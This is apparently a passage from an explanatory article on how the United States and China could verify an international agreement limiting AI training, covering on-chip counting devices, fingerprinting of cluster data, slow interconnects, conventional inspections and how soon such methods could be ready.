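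Engineers are working on ways to reveal less during an inspection, including a monitoring device that both countries help to design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to seal a second processor in the same case as the AI chip. This processor would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip and count the operations, so it could report that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing what the run was for. If the design were public, engineers from both countries could check it for back doors.

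Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. The two sides could build more devices than they need, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and install the rest. Britain and Norway tried joint design in a nuclear disarmament project that began in 2007. Their specialists built a device that measured radiation from a sealed container but showed only whether the contents had passed the test. However, the two countries are allies, and they used a mock warhead.

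Monitoring outside the chip would avoid the need to trust the chip's maker, and could work on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. But a monitoring device usually contains its own processor, and the two governments might not agree on who should make it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to solve this problem by recording fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a much larger file, and any change to the file changes the code. The owner can keep the data private, but can't later replace it with harmless-looking data without inspectors noticing. The fingerprints provide raw evidence about declared chips, which inspectors would then have to interpret, but don't help inspectors find undeclared ones.

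A cruder way to prevent training is to connect chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would let a company serve its users but not train a new model. DeepSeek trained V3 despite the slower connections that the 2022 export rules imposed, so an agreement would need to require much slower ones.

Inspectors could also rely on ordinary methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests security cameras, suppliers' documents and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspection. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so makers of cooling or electrical equipment may know about a site that is missing from the chip records. Whistleblowers could reveal sites too small to recognise in satellite images.

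### How ready the methods are

Recent technical reviews differ more in tone than in substance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if governments needed one very soon, given strong political will and some participation by the monitored countries. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed, including mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model and devices that count a chip's operations.

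Both can be right, because the methods that are ready now are mostly simple ones such as inspectors, cameras and power meters. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already prevent violations in declared facilities, since they could cut the power as a last resort. They think an agreement would fail first at finding hidden facilities. They don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

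Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic is promising but far from usable. Ansari cites tests in which such software was 95% accurate. Suppose inspectors used it on 1,000 clusters, ten of which were secretly training models, and it misclassified 5% of each group. It would catch nine or ten of the ten but raise about 50 false alarms. The tests also did not include anyone trying to fool the software.

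The sealed counting devices are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them, or between 2032 and 2034 if companies began now. Scher and colleagues think adding devices to existing chips would take only one or two years once the technology was ready and governments knew where the chips were. Both forecasts draw on the same 2024 report, so they aren't independent. Ansari also warns that the narrow supply chain might not last long enough. If China has a large chip industry of its own by the early 2030s, American and Taiwanese companies could no longer put the devices in most of the world's AI chips.

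An agreement made before then would have to rely on methods that reveal a lot, such as visits to data centres by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries test verification methods before any limit takes effect. They could start with one civilian data centre in each country that runs only old models, where inspectors would learn little of military or commercial value. The test could include both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and the US wouldn't have to change its export rules first.
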